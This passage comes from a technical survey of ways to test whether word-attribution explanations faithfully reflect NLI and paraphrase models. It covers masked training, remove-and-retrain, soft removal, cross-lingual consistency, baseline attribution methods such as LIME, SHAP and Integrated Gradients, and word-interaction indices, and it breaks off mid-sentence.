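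Keeping the original label looks wrong when removing words has changed the correct answer. One defense is that the masks show that evidence is missing, so the model can do no better than estimate the label from the words that remain. Given "a man playing" followed by four masks, it should spread its probability over the three labels. This defense is weaker when words are deleted instead of masked, because the model can't tell whether "a man playing" is a shortened hypothesis or one that someone wrote that way.

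Accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.8% to 85.1% on SNLI and by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on inputs with words removed rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement almost stopped mattering. The faithfulness scores changed a lot. The table gives some of them for BERT on SNLI, in percentage points. Anchors searches for words that nearly always preserve the answer, and integrated gradients is an attribution method based on the model's gradients. The bottom row is the best of many random sets of words.

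| Explanation | Sufficiency, ordinary model (lower is better) | Sufficiency, model trained on broken inputs | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, model trained on broken inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

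With the ordinary model, random search found fragments that made the model slightly more confident than the full pair did. That is a perfect sufficiency score, but a few scattered words are unlikely to contain all the evidence. With the model trained on broken inputs, the same search left a confidence gap of 15 points between the full pair and the fragments. Hase and colleagues think that an ordinary model's confidence jumps to 0 or 1 more easily on unfamiliar input, and that a search can exploit this. The ranking of explanation methods also changed, as Anchors beat LIME on sufficiency for the ordinary model but lost to it for the other one. The two models may rely on different words, so these differences may not all be corrections.

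The method assumes that training on random removals prepares a model for removals based on an explanation. Training on real explanations would match the test better but could require up to a thousand times as many runs of the model. The amounts removed also differ, since the training copies keep at most half of the tokens, while the inputs used to measure comprehensiveness keep at least half.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) left half of each training batch intact. For each example in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked tokens at random at that rate. They trained RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI, Quora Question Pairs and MRPC, and found no loss of performance on intact inputs.

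They also check whether the masked training worked, which earlier researchers had mostly assumed. They run the model on randomly masked validation data and record its internal activations. Then they mask the test data according to an explanation and use a statistical test to see whether the new activations are unusual compared with the recorded ones. Inputs passed consistently only after the masked training. Passing does not prove that an input is familiar to the model, because the test can only detect unfamiliar inputs.

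Madsen and colleagues mask the top 10% of tokens, recompute the attributions on the masked input, mask another 10%, and continue until every token is masked. An explanation counts as faithful if performance falls faster than it does with random masking. Recomputing matters in the "nobody" and "sleeping" case from the previous section because "sleeping" may become the most important word once "nobody" is masked, and the original attributions would not show this.

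Methods that themselves work by masking words scored as the most faithful. Madsen and colleagues expected this, because their procedure trains the model on the kind of masked inputs these methods depend on. The result is also partly built in, since one of the methods searches directly for the masking order that gives the best score.

The experiment has a serious gap for sentence pairs because Madsen and colleagues mask only the first text, which is the premise in SNLI and MultiNLI and the first question in the Quora data. This avoids empty hypotheses, but the test can mask only "guitar" in the first text, never "banjo" in the second. It also cannot detect shortcuts in SNLI hypotheses. If a model answers "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "nobody", masking the premise in any order will make little difference, and even a perfect explanation will look no better than a random one.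 Anyone who uses this method on pairs should mask both texts, in training and in the test.

The method takes little compute by the standards of the field. On one V100, an older data-centre GPU, training the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa took about five hours on SNLI, a little longer on the Quora data, and 12 minutes on MRPC. Scoring an explanation method then took between one and five minutes, plus the time to compute the attributions, which was 12 minutes for masking each word of SNLI in turn. The main drawback is that the developer has to plan for the method, because it doesn't work on a model already trained in the ordinary way.

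### Removing words and retraining

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Madsen, Meade and colleagues train a new model after each removal. They call the procedure Recursive ROAR, where ROAR stands for "remove and retrain". They mask the words with the highest attributions throughout the dataset, train a new model on the masked data, and compare its performance with that of a model trained on randomly masked data. Then they recompute the attributions and mask more words. They tried four attribution methods on eight datasets, with RoBERTa and with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes words in order. A method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, so a method that does well on film reviews may not do well on NLI.

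Each model in this procedure is tested on the kind of input it was trained on, but none of the retrained models is the one that gave the original answer. Suppose the original model recognizes contradictions by the word "nobody" and ignores "sleeping". A faithful explanation marks "nobody", so the researcher masks it everywhere and retrains. The new model will probably learn to use "sleeping" instead, and its accuracy will barely fall, so the explanation gets a poor score even though it was right about the original model. Masking "sleeping" in the next round helps, but the score still measures how much information the dataset contains without certain words rather than what the original model relied on.

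Madsen and colleagues themselves raise this objection to retraining in their 2023 paper, and add two more. First, the attributions for a training example depend on its correct label, so the pattern of masked words can reveal that label to the new model. Second, retraining takes a lot of GPU time. Masking in steps of 10% requires about ten new models for each attribution method. At five hours per model, that is roughly two days for one method on SNLI, before any repeat runs.

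### Removing words by degrees

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid whole gaps. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and they set a random part of that list to zero. For an attribution a between 0 and 1, each number survives with probability

q = 1 − a for soft comprehensiveness

q = a for soft sufficiency

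If "banjo" has an attribution of 0.8 and "the" has 0.05, soft comprehensiveness removes about 80% of "banjo" and 5% of "the". Soft sufficiency keeps those percentages instead. Both scores are then calculated like the ordinary ones, except that negative changes count as zero and the result is rescaled relative to an input of all zeros. The soft scores don't require choosing how many words to remove, and they can differ between two explanations that rank the words identically but weight them differently. But they also depend on how the attributions are scaled, because halving every attribution halves the amount that soft comprehensiveness removes.

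To compare the soft and ordinary scores, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each one rated a real attribution method above random attributions. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. For sufficiency the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. The improvement is clear, but the level is unimpressive, since flipping a coin would give 50%. (Ties may explain some of this. Treating every negative change as zero makes ties more likely, and a tie counts as a failure.)

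None of their four datasets is a standard NLI or paraphrase dataset. The nearest in form is probably Evidence Inference, where the model has to infer from a medical abstract how two treatments compare, and its texts average 363 tokens. It is therefore an open question whether soft removal helps with a seven-word hypothesis. The method also assumes that a half-erased word is closer to the model's training inputs than a missing one. This is plausible because many models are trained with dropout, which zeroes a small random share of their internal values, but dropout does not usually erase 80% of a single word. Soft removal takes little compute and needs no training, only access to the model's word vectors.

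### Using translations instead of damaged sentences

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, remove nothing at all. They start from a principle of Jacovi and Goldberg's, that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. A sentence and its translation are similar inputs, and both are natural text. The test on XNLI works as follows:

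1. Train a multilingual model on English NLI data.
2. Compute attributions for an English pair and for its translation.
3. Use a word-alignment program to match the words. Where several foreign words match one English word, add up their attributions. The German "20 Uhr" matches "8pm", so "8pm" gets the sum for "20" and "Uhr".
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the English attributions and the matched ones, and average it over all pairs and languages.

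Zaman and Belinkov used two models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, with three training runs each. The main results average over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. They tested eight attribution methods and calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the English pairs. Five of the methods score every number in a word's vector, and the table shows the version that combines those scores by overall size, ignoring signs.

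| Attribution method | Correlation across languages (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.72 | 0.315 | 0.248 |
| Activation | 0.70 | 0.311 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.310 | 0.267 |
| Saliency | 0.57 | 0.316 | 0.264 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.57 | 0.316 | 0.264 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.23 | 0.291 | 0.279 |
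| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.290 | 0.289 |
| LIME | 0.04 | 0.297 | 0.289 |

Across all versions of the methods, the correlations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.25, while the removal scores barely varied (0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency). Zaman and Belinkov conclude that noise from unnatural inputs hides the differences in the removal scores. They may be right, but a wide spread doesn't by itself show that a test is good. Much of the spread in the correlations comes from how a method combines the numbers for each word. When they averaged the numbers instead, so that positive and negative values cancelled, the correlation for guided backpropagation fell from 0.57 to 0.003.

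The result for activation is a bigger problem, because this method comes second with 0.70 even though its scores do not depend on the model's answer. It takes them from the model's embedding layer, so a word's score is the size of its input vector. A rule that scored words by their number of letters would probably do fairly well too, since long words often have long translations. Jacovi and Goldberg's principle allows a researcher to reject inconsistent explanations, but consistent explanations are not necessarily faithful.

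Low correlations are also ambiguous. Zaman and Belinkov gave LIME only 50 altered copies of each pair to learn from, so much of the disagreement between languages could be sampling noise. Hase and colleagues gave LIME nearly a thousand, and it did better than integrated gradients on both SNLI scores.

The test assumes that a model has matching reasons for its answers in different languages. Madsen and colleagues doubt this, because languages differ in their grammar and may have different spurious cues. If the model's reasons differ, a faithful method should give different explanations. The models' accuracy supports this doubt. Multilingual BERT got 81% of the English pairs right and 70% of the Bulgarian ones, so for at least a tenth of the pairs it was right in English and wrong in Bulgarian. There is no reason for the explanations to match in those cases, but they still count towards the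 average.

Zaman and Belinkov checked part of the assumption. They found that the internal representations of translations were more similar in multilingual models than in models trained on a single language. Similar representations make similar reasons more likely but do not guarantee them. When Zaman and Belinkov replaced the word alignments with random ones, the correlations fell to nearly zero, so the alignments contribute information. Averaged over all methods, the correlation was 0.41 for Spanish but only 0.14 for Thai, and it tended to be higher in languages where the model was more accurate. A low score in a language the model handles badly is therefore weak evidence against the attribution method.

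### Making training a condition of the test

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose making masked training a requirement rather than a remedy. They define a faithful attribution by two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the attribution predicts the effect of a change to the input within a stated tolerance. Validity means that the change is of a kind that the model's training included or explicitly prepared it for. They credit the 2023 paper with meeting the validity condition for masks when training on a particular task, and they extend the idea to pre-training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked tokens at every masking rate from none to all, so its training covers masked inputs.

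By this standard, most published comprehensiveness scores on NLI do not count, because they come from ordinary models. That seems too strict as a general rule. If deleting "banjo" changes an ordinary model's answer, the answer does depend on that word, and a user who tends to leave out words might want to know that. The rule makes more sense when people use such scores, as they usually do, to claim that the model learned to treat "banjo" as evidence. Training with random masks also does not guarantee sensible behaviour on the masks that an explanation selects, so the statistical check from 2023 is still worth running.

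### Choosing a procedure

The choice depends mostly on what the researcher can do with the model:

- **The model is still in training.** Include masked copies at all rates, mask both texts, and check that the masked test inputs look familiar to the model. For a RoBERTa-sized model this takes a few GPU hours on SNLI and minutes on MRPC.
- **The weights are available but the model is fixed.** Use the attention mask or the mask token, and repeat the test with another replacement to see whether the ranking of explanations holds. Soft removal is a cheap extra. For a multilingual model, so is the translation test with a gradient-based method, but only as a check for inconsistency.
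- **Only the model's answers are available.** The researcher can then change only the text. Deletion and replacement words both work, but someone should read a sample of the altered pairs and note how often the correct label has changed. With a chat model, another option is to replace words with a visible marker such as "REDACTED" and explain the marker in the prompt.
- **The question is about the dataset.** Retraining is worth its price if the aim is to find out which words any model could use to predict the labels, and if there is GPU time for dozens of training runs.

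## Running the word-level baselines

A new explanation method is of little use until it beats random word selection and established attribution methods on the same model, with the same removal procedure and the same number of words. If deleting the new method's top four words lowers the probability of contradiction by 0.30, a reader needs to know how much deleting four random words, or an established method's top four, would lower it.

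A random-word baseline is harder to beat on short pairs than on long texts. The guitar pair has 15 words, so four random ones include "guitar" or "banjo" 48% of the time. In an 800-word film review, four random words would include one of two key words about 1% of the time. The random baseline should average results over several draws per example. A baseline that draws only content words is also harder to beat than one that can draw "the" and full stops.

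Kim, Jang and Allan (2020), in *Explaining Text Matching on Neural Natural Language Inference*, added a baseline that scores words by rarity, without using the model. On contradictions in MultiNLI, 36% of its top words were ones that people had marked as conflicting, compared with 29% for random words. That comparison measures plausibility, but rarity is also a good baseline for deletion tests because it shows how much of a score comes from preferring unusual words.

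### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, deletes or masks one word at a time:

aᵢ = p(x) − p(x without word i)

Suppose the probability of contradiction is 0.96 for the full guitar pair, 0.78 without "guitar", 0.74 without "banjo" and 0.70 without both. (These numbers are invented, and the one for "guitar" differs slightly from the earlier example.) Leave-one-out gives "guitar" a score of 0.18 and "banjo" a score of 0.22. The scores add up to 0.40, but deleting both words lowers the probability by only 0.26.

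Shapley values avoid this mismatch. They start from the input without the words, put the words back one at a time, and average each word's contribution over every possible order. With two words there are two orders:

| Order of return | Rise from "guitar" | Rise from "banjo" |
|---|---|---|
| "guitar", then "banjo" | 0.74 − 0.70 = 0.04 | 0.96 − 0.74 = 0.22 |
| "banjo", then "guitar" | 0.96 − 0.78 = 0.18 | 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08 |
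| Average (Shapley value) | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.26, as they must. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0.14 more, which is the interaction between the two words. Each word's Shapley value is its leave-one-out score minus half of this interaction.

This calculation leaves the other 13 words in place. Treating all 15 words this way requires the model's answer on 2¹⁵ = 32,768 versions of the pair, and every extra word doubles the number. Researchers therefore estimate the values. Shapley sampling tries a limited number of random orders. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the answers on altered copies, with one coefficient per word. A copy that keeps s of the M words gets the weight

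(M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s))

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from M. With these weights, and a fit that is exact for the full and the empty input, the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the copies cover every subset. The largest weights go to copies that keep almost all of the words or almost none. The nearly empty copies are a weakness on NLI, because an ordinary model has never met a pair with one word in it.

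### LIME

LIME also fits a linear model to altered copies, but it gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. In the two-word example, equal weights on the four versions of the pair would give 0.11 and 0.15, the same as the Shapley values. If the version without either word had no weight, the result would be 0.18 and 0.22, the same as leave-one-out. LIME's scores lie between these two results, depending on how quickly the weight falls with distance from the original.

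With a real pair, LIME uses only a random sample of the copies, so its scores also contain sampling noise. The sample size varies between papers, from 50 copies per pair in Zaman and Belinkov to 5,000 in Kim and colleagues. LIME results are hard to interpret when the sample size isn't reported.

### Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

Gradient-based methods look inside the model. BERT represents each token as 768 numbers, and one backward pass through the network gives the rate at which the output changes with each of them. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient:

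uᵢₖ = xᵢₖ × ∂p/∂xᵢₖ

where xᵢₖ is number k in the vector for word i. The sum over k estimates the effect of shrinking the word's vector to zero, on the assumption that the gradient stays the same all the way down. It often doesn't. A model that is 99% sure of its answer may have a nearly flat output around the full input, and the gradient there can be tiny even for a word that matters.

Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging gradients along a straight path from a reference input x′ to the real one:

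IGᵢₖ = (xᵢₖ − x′ᵢₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂p(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢₖ dα

The invented example shows how the gradient methods relate to the deletion methods. Let g and b be the amounts of "guitar" and "banjo" present, from 0 to 1, and suppose the model computes p = 0.70 + 0.04g + 0.08b + 0.14gb. This formula reproduces all four probabilities. The gradients at the full input are 0.18 for g and 0.22 for b, so gradient times input matches leave-one-out. Their averages along the path from zero to the full input are 0.11 and 0.15, so Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley values. Real networks are much less smooth than this formula, so these matches no longer hold.

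Integrated Gradients scores add up to p(x) − p(x′), so they explain only the difference between the model's output for the pair x and its output for a reference input x′. The reference may be a pair of zero vectors, padding tokens or mask tokens. If a model gives the reference a 0.90 probability of "neutral" and a real pair 0.95, the scores add up to only 0.05, and small errors can decide the ranking of the words. KernelSHAP has the same problem, so anyone who uses either method on NLI should report the model's three class probabilities for the reference.

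### Combining the numbers for each word

Researchers have to combine the 768 scores for each token into one. Adding and averaging rank the tokens the same way, since every token has the same number of scores. The usual alternative is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared scores, which measures overall size and ignores signs.

In Zaman and Belinkov's translation test, averaging instead of taking the norm hurt gradient times input as badly as it hurt guided backpropagation, cutting its correlation from 0.72 to 0.06. Yet for gradient times input, the average is the version with a clear interpretation, as an estimated change in probability. But the norm ranks a word that pushes the model away from its answer as high as one that supports it, even though deleting the opposing word makes the model more confident.

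The results also depend on which output a method explains. Zaman and Belinkov computed every attribution once for the probability of the model's top label and once for the loss, which measures error against the correct label. With averaged scores, switching to the loss moved Integrated Gradients from tenth to first of 13 versions on sufficiency (from 0.286 to 0.231, where lower is better). However, when the model is wrong, an attribution computed for the loss explains an answer that the model did not choose.

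Some words are split into several tokens, as when "unloading" becomes "un" and "loading". Kim and colleagues give such a word the highest score among its tokens. Adding the token scores is more natural for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients because it preserves the total score, but it favours words that the tokenizer splits.

### Attention weights

Attention weights record how much each token draws on every other token. The model already computes them when it makes a prediction, but the evaluator has to choose which ones to use. The BERT model that Chen and colleagues explain has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it produces 144 sets of weights for each sentence pair. A common choice is to average the heads in the last layer and use the weights from the position where the model makes its prediction.

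Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot mark evidence against an answer. They are also the same for all three labels. A high weight on "banjo" therefore does not show whether the word supports contradiction or counts against entailment.

### Methods that learn which words to keep

L2X trains a second network to choose a fixed number of words that carry as much information as possible about the original model's answer. Training uses the whole training set but needs only the original model's output probabilities. After training, the second network produces an explanation in one run. The results depend on the number of words and on how well the second network has learned to choose them. Changing the original model requires retraining the second network.

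The information-bottleneck method, IBA, works on one example at a time. It mixes each word's internal vector h with random noise ε:

z = λh + (1 − λ)ε

It then adjusts λ to let through as little information as possible while preserving the model's answer. Words that must stay free of noise to preserve the answer get high scores. The researcher chooses which layer receives the noise and how heavily to penalize information.

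IMASK, the simplest of the three, learns a probability of keeping each word. It multiplies the vectors of dropped words by zero and is trained to preserve the model's label with as few words as possible. Because the choice to keep or drop a word is discrete and has no gradient, training uses a smooth approximation. The main setting is the penalty on keeping words. Chen and colleagues also use IMASK to shortlist ten words before running their own method.

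All three methods look for words that are enough to produce the model's answer. Sufficiency measures this more closely than comprehensiveness does, so a comparison that reports only comprehensiveness may underrate these methods.

### Access and cost

The table lists the access and compute each method needs. The numbers of runs for leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients come from Kim and colleagues, and the times come from Chen and colleagues, who explained BERT's answers on e-SNLI with one GTX 1080, an older consumer graphics card.

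| Method | Access needed | Cost per explanation | Settings to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | none | none | eligible words, number of draws |
| Leave-one-out | output probabilities | one run per token, about 40 on MultiNLI | what replaces the word |
| LIME | output probabilities | 50 to 5,000 runs; 13.4 seconds | number of copies, weighting |
| KernelSHAP | output probabilities | often thousands of runs | number of copies, reference |
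| Gradient times input | weights | one forward and one backward run | average or norm, output explained |
| Integrated Gradients | weights | 300 forward and backward runs | reference, number of steps |
| Attention | internal values | none beyond the ordinary run | layer, heads |
| L2X | output probabilities | 0.02 seconds, after training | number of words, second network |
| IBA | weights | 3.3 seconds | layer, information penalty |
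| IMASK | weights | 0.6 seconds | penalty on kept words |

LIME takes 13.4 seconds to explain each pair, or about seven and a half hours for 2,000 pairs, compared with about 20 minutes for IMASK. These times depend heavily on the code. LIME took 20.2 seconds per pair with the decomposable attention model, although that model has about a tenth of BERT's parameters.

Running time matters more with large language models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes SHAP as rigorous but slow. An earlier SHAP-based measure handled only about 100 examples, while a LIME version made it possible to process tens of thousands. The older methods are still the standard baselines. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares its own method with gradient times input, LIME, occlusion and other methods on six language models.

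### The 2020 diagnostic study

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) published the best-known early comparison on NLI in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained a CNN (which looks for patterns in short runs of words), an LSTM and a Transformer (BERT) separately on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets. On e-SNLI, the models had F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances the labels, of 0.77, 0.79 and 0.89 respectively. Each score is an average over five models with different random starting values.

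The word-level baselines were leave-one-out, Shapley sampling, LIME and three gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, and guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients at certain points in the network. Faithfulness was measured as the area under the curve of the model's performance as the top 10% of tokens are masked, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. A smaller area means that performance collapsed sooner. The table shows the results on e-SNLI, where random scores got 56.05.

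| Method (lower is better) | Transformer | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 37.05 | 31.55 | 37.95 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 38.01 | 34.16 | 38.26 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 38.01 | 34.16 | 38.17 |
| Gradient times input, average | 56.98 | 47.06 | 49.52 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 56.16 | 51.93 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.05 | 51.78 | 51.05 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.24 | 54.32 | 54.73 |

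Gradient times input with the L2 norm did best on all three models, and the other gradient methods with the norm were close behind. With averaging instead of the norm, gradient times input did slightly worse than random on the Transformer. Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient-based explanations were the best overall, although Shapley sampling, LIME and leave-one-out were better at predicting the model's confidence.

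Some of the numbers should be read with caution. The Shapley result for the Transformer is identical to the random one, down to the standard deviation, and may be a misprint. Guided backpropagation only changes gradients at a component called ReLU, and BERT uses a different component there, so on BERT it is not really a separate method from the plain gradient. LIME's result for the Transformer varied a lot between the five models, with a standard deviation of 10.8. LIME also took about four times as much computation as a gradient on e-SNLI but about 570 times as much on the tweets, which are of similar length, presumably because the number of altered copies differed.

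The poor result for leave-one-out is the strangest, since this method directly measures the effect of removing each word. This may be because Atanasova and colleagues replaced words with a zero value to compute the attributions, but with a mask token to test them. The two replacements can affect an ordinary model quite differently.

### What later tests changed

In a 2023 test by Madsen and colleagues, the gradient methods lost their lead on models trained with masked inputs, and methods based on masking did best. Madsen and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is valid only on such models. Masked training also made some gradient methods more faithful, so the 2020 scores may have understated both kinds of method.

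Sun and colleagues tested two methods missing from the 2020 study, attention and Integrated Gradients, along with Shapley values. Because Shapley values take so much computation, the researchers explained only 4,000 examples from each part of SNLI and of their fact-checking dataset. Among single-word explanations, attention scored highest on comprehensiveness for BERT, and Shapley values scored highest for BART. Both generally beat Integrated Gradients. No method consistently led on sufficiency, but all the single-word explanations beat random words on both scores.

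Attention's success is surprising because it has a poor reputation and did worse than random on sufficiency in DeYoung and colleagues' test. The two studies used different models and different versions of the score, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Still, neither attention nor gradients can be ruled out without testing. The 2020 ranking is now mainly of historical interest, but Zaman and Belinkov also found that averaging has a large effect. A paper on NLI today should include at least one deletion-based method and one gradient-based method with the L2 norm, and preferably a model with masked training.

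### Why the methods disagree on NLI

The methods disagree partly because their definitions differ, even when each result is calculated correctly. In the earlier hypothesis with both "nobody" and "sleeping", suppose the probability of contradiction is 0.95 if at least one word is present and 0.35 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives both words zero, while Shapley values give each 0.30. IMASK, which searches for the smallest set that preserves the answer, may keep one word and drop the other more or less by chance.

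Madsen and colleagues (2026) object that gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, which need not match the effect of removing a word. If deleting "banjo" produces an odd sentence, the two kinds of method are also effectively testing the model on different inputs.

Part of the disagreement between methods comes from picking different words in the same phrase. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, compared six methods on the 9,842 test pairs of e-SNLI, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The methods were LIME, a variant of SHAP, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and versions of the last two multiplied by the input. Punctuation made up about 10% of the top four tokens from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, and a smaller share for LIME, the SHAP variant and the plain gradient.

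Kamp and colleagues then looked at 1,963 two-word phrases like "the ships" that several of the methods had selected. The plain gradient picked the noun in 99% of them. Gradient times input picked "the" in nearly half of those cases. The two methods rarely picked both words, so they often appeared to disagree when they had selected different words from the same phrase.

To measure this, Kamp and colleagues divided the sentence pairs into syntactic spans, such as noun phrases and verb phrases, and counted a span as selected if a method had picked any token in it. Their agreement score is 0.5 when two methods share nothing and 1 when they select the same items. If each picks four tokens and they share two, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The average over all pairs of methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans. They put chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans, so the improvement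 on spans looks real.

Those chance levels assume four selected tokens, but the agreement scores come from a rule that lets the number vary and usually selects more. Kamp and colleagues also compared each method with a shuffled copy of its own scores, which accounts for this difference. This chance agreement averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans across the six methods. Actual agreement is only about 0.03 higher for both, so the advantage of spans disappears. However, when they counted only positive scores, every method agreed with the others more than with its shuffled copy. The example of "the ships" is still good evidence that methods select different words within a phrase, but spans do not seem to explain most of the disagreement.

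Agreement on spans also does not help a method in a deletion test. For example, deleting "floor" from "the floor" may remove the contradiction, but deleting "the" leaves it intact. One remedy is to delete whole spans for every method, keeping the total number of deleted words the same, and report that result next to the ordinary one. Researchers also should not simply trust the majority of methods, because *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that, for a model's internal features, agreement among attribution methods did not track agreement with causal effects.

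## Computing interactions between words in the two texts

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values differ on the guitar pair because "guitar" and "banjo" interact. A researcher can measure the interaction directly by running the model with both words, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

Here f is the model's output, such as the probability of contradiction, and the other 13 words stay in place. With the invented probabilities from the previous section, the interaction is 0.96 − 0.74 − 0.78 + 0.70 = 0.14.

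This equals the amount by which the sum of the two leave-one-out scores exceeds the joint effect (0.18 + 0.22 = 0.40, against 0.26), because subtracting the joint effect from that sum gives the formula above.

An interaction can be negative, and a large one does not mean that deleting both words has a large effect. The table gives two more invented examples.

| Words | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
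|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "guitar" and "banjo" (contradiction) | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| "nobody" and "sleeping" (contradiction) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.35 | −0.60 |
| "helmets" in each Viking question (paraphrase) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

"Nobody" and "sleeping" have a negative interaction because either word is enough by itself. "Helmets" has the largest interaction because the model responds to the mismatch created by deleting the word from only one question. Deleting it from both questions changes nothing.

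The interaction also depends on the scale of f. Suppose two cues each independently add 2 to the log-odds of contradiction, starting from a probability of 0.50. Either cue alone raises the probability to 0.88, and both together raise it to 0.98. The interaction is zero in log-odds but −0.28 in probability, because probabilities cannot go above 1. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's raw class score for classification, which avoids this ceiling. Probabilities are easier to read, but a negative interaction between two strong cues may mean very little on that scale.

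### Averaging over different contexts

The interaction is 0.14 when the rest of the guitar pair is intact, but it might be larger or smaller without "stage" and "floor". The Shapley interaction index therefore averages the four-run difference over every possible set of the other words. The guitar pair has 13 other words, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 sets. The index gives each set size, from 0 to 13 words, the same total weight. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set the same weight, so most of the weight falls on sets that keep about half of the other words. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write both indices as the same sum with different weights.

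Averaging over contexts has the same weakness on NLI as KernelSHAP, because many of the contexts are nearly empty. For a claim about this pair as written, the plain four-run difference may be the better measure.

The indices also differ in whether their scores add up to the total effect. If only "guitar" and "banjo" vary, the total effect is 0.26, and the Shapley interaction index gives the pair 0.14. Adding the words' Shapley values, 0.11 and 0.15, to the pair's score gives 0.40, which is more than the total effect. The Shapley-Taylor index also gives the pair 0.14, but it scores each word by its effect when the other is missing. These scores are 0.04 and 0.08, so all three add up to 0.26. A third index, Faith-Shap, fits a formula with single-word and pair terms to the model's outputs. It gives the same three scores as Shapley-Taylor here, but the indices can differ on longer texts.

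*Faith-Shap* (2022) compares three interaction indices on a review that says the writer was "blown away" by the film *Satya*. For the pair "blown" and "away", Faith-Shap gives 0.293, the Shapley interaction index 0.318 and Shapley-Taylor 0.345. For "time" and "Satya", the values are −0.091, −0.167 and −0.151, in the same order. The indices agree reasonably well on the obvious pair and much less on the weaker one, so a paper should name the index it used.

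### Scores for groups and for one word given another

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, introduced Archipelago, which works in two stages. It looks for pairs of words whose effects do not add up, and clusters them into groups. Then it scores each group I as

φ(I) = f(only the words in I) − f(empty input)

For "guitar" and "banjo", the model would receive one word as the premise and the other as the hypothesis. The score measures the group's whole effect, including what each word contributes alone, so a high score does not by itself show an interaction. Only the first stage tests for interactions. The user usually sets the number of groups. *H-Sets* (2026), for example, fixes it at five when comparing Archipelago with its own method on images.

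*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) defines group ablation, which takes the opposite approach by measuring how much the model's output falls when both words are removed from the full input. This measure also includes each word's separate effect. Archipelago's score is closer to sufficiency and group ablation's is closer to comprehensiveness, so the two can disagree about a pair of words for the same reasons that sufficiency and comprehensiveness do.

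Bivariate Shapley gives a separate score for each direction. Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, define the importance of word i when word j is present as

B(i given j) = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d! × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

where d is the number of words and the sum covers the sets S that contain j but not i. These are the terms of the ordinary Shapley value in which j is already there.

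In an example from Masoomi and colleagues, a model classifies "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful" as negative. Judged by its ordinary Shapley value, "surprisingly" pushes the prediction strongly towards positive. Under Bivariate Shapley, it has no influence when "worst" is present, while "worst" keeps its influence when "surprisingly" is present. Neither "awful" nor "worst" has any influence when the other is present, which they interpret as the words being interchangeable. "Nobody" and "sleeping" would give the same pattern, with no influence in either direction, although each has a Shapley value of 0.30.

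Two words that do not interact at all still get scores equal to half of their Shapley values, because each word comes before the other in half of all orders. If only "guitar" and "banjo" vary, "guitar" gets 0.09 given "banjo", and "banjo" gets 0.11 given "guitar". The 0.09 for "guitar" should therefore be compared with half of its Shapley value, 0.055, rather than with zero.

### Integrated Hessians

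*Explaining Explanations* (2020) applies Integrated Gradients to its own output. The ordinary method gives word i a score, and the second application measures how much of that score is due to word j. For two different input values this works out as

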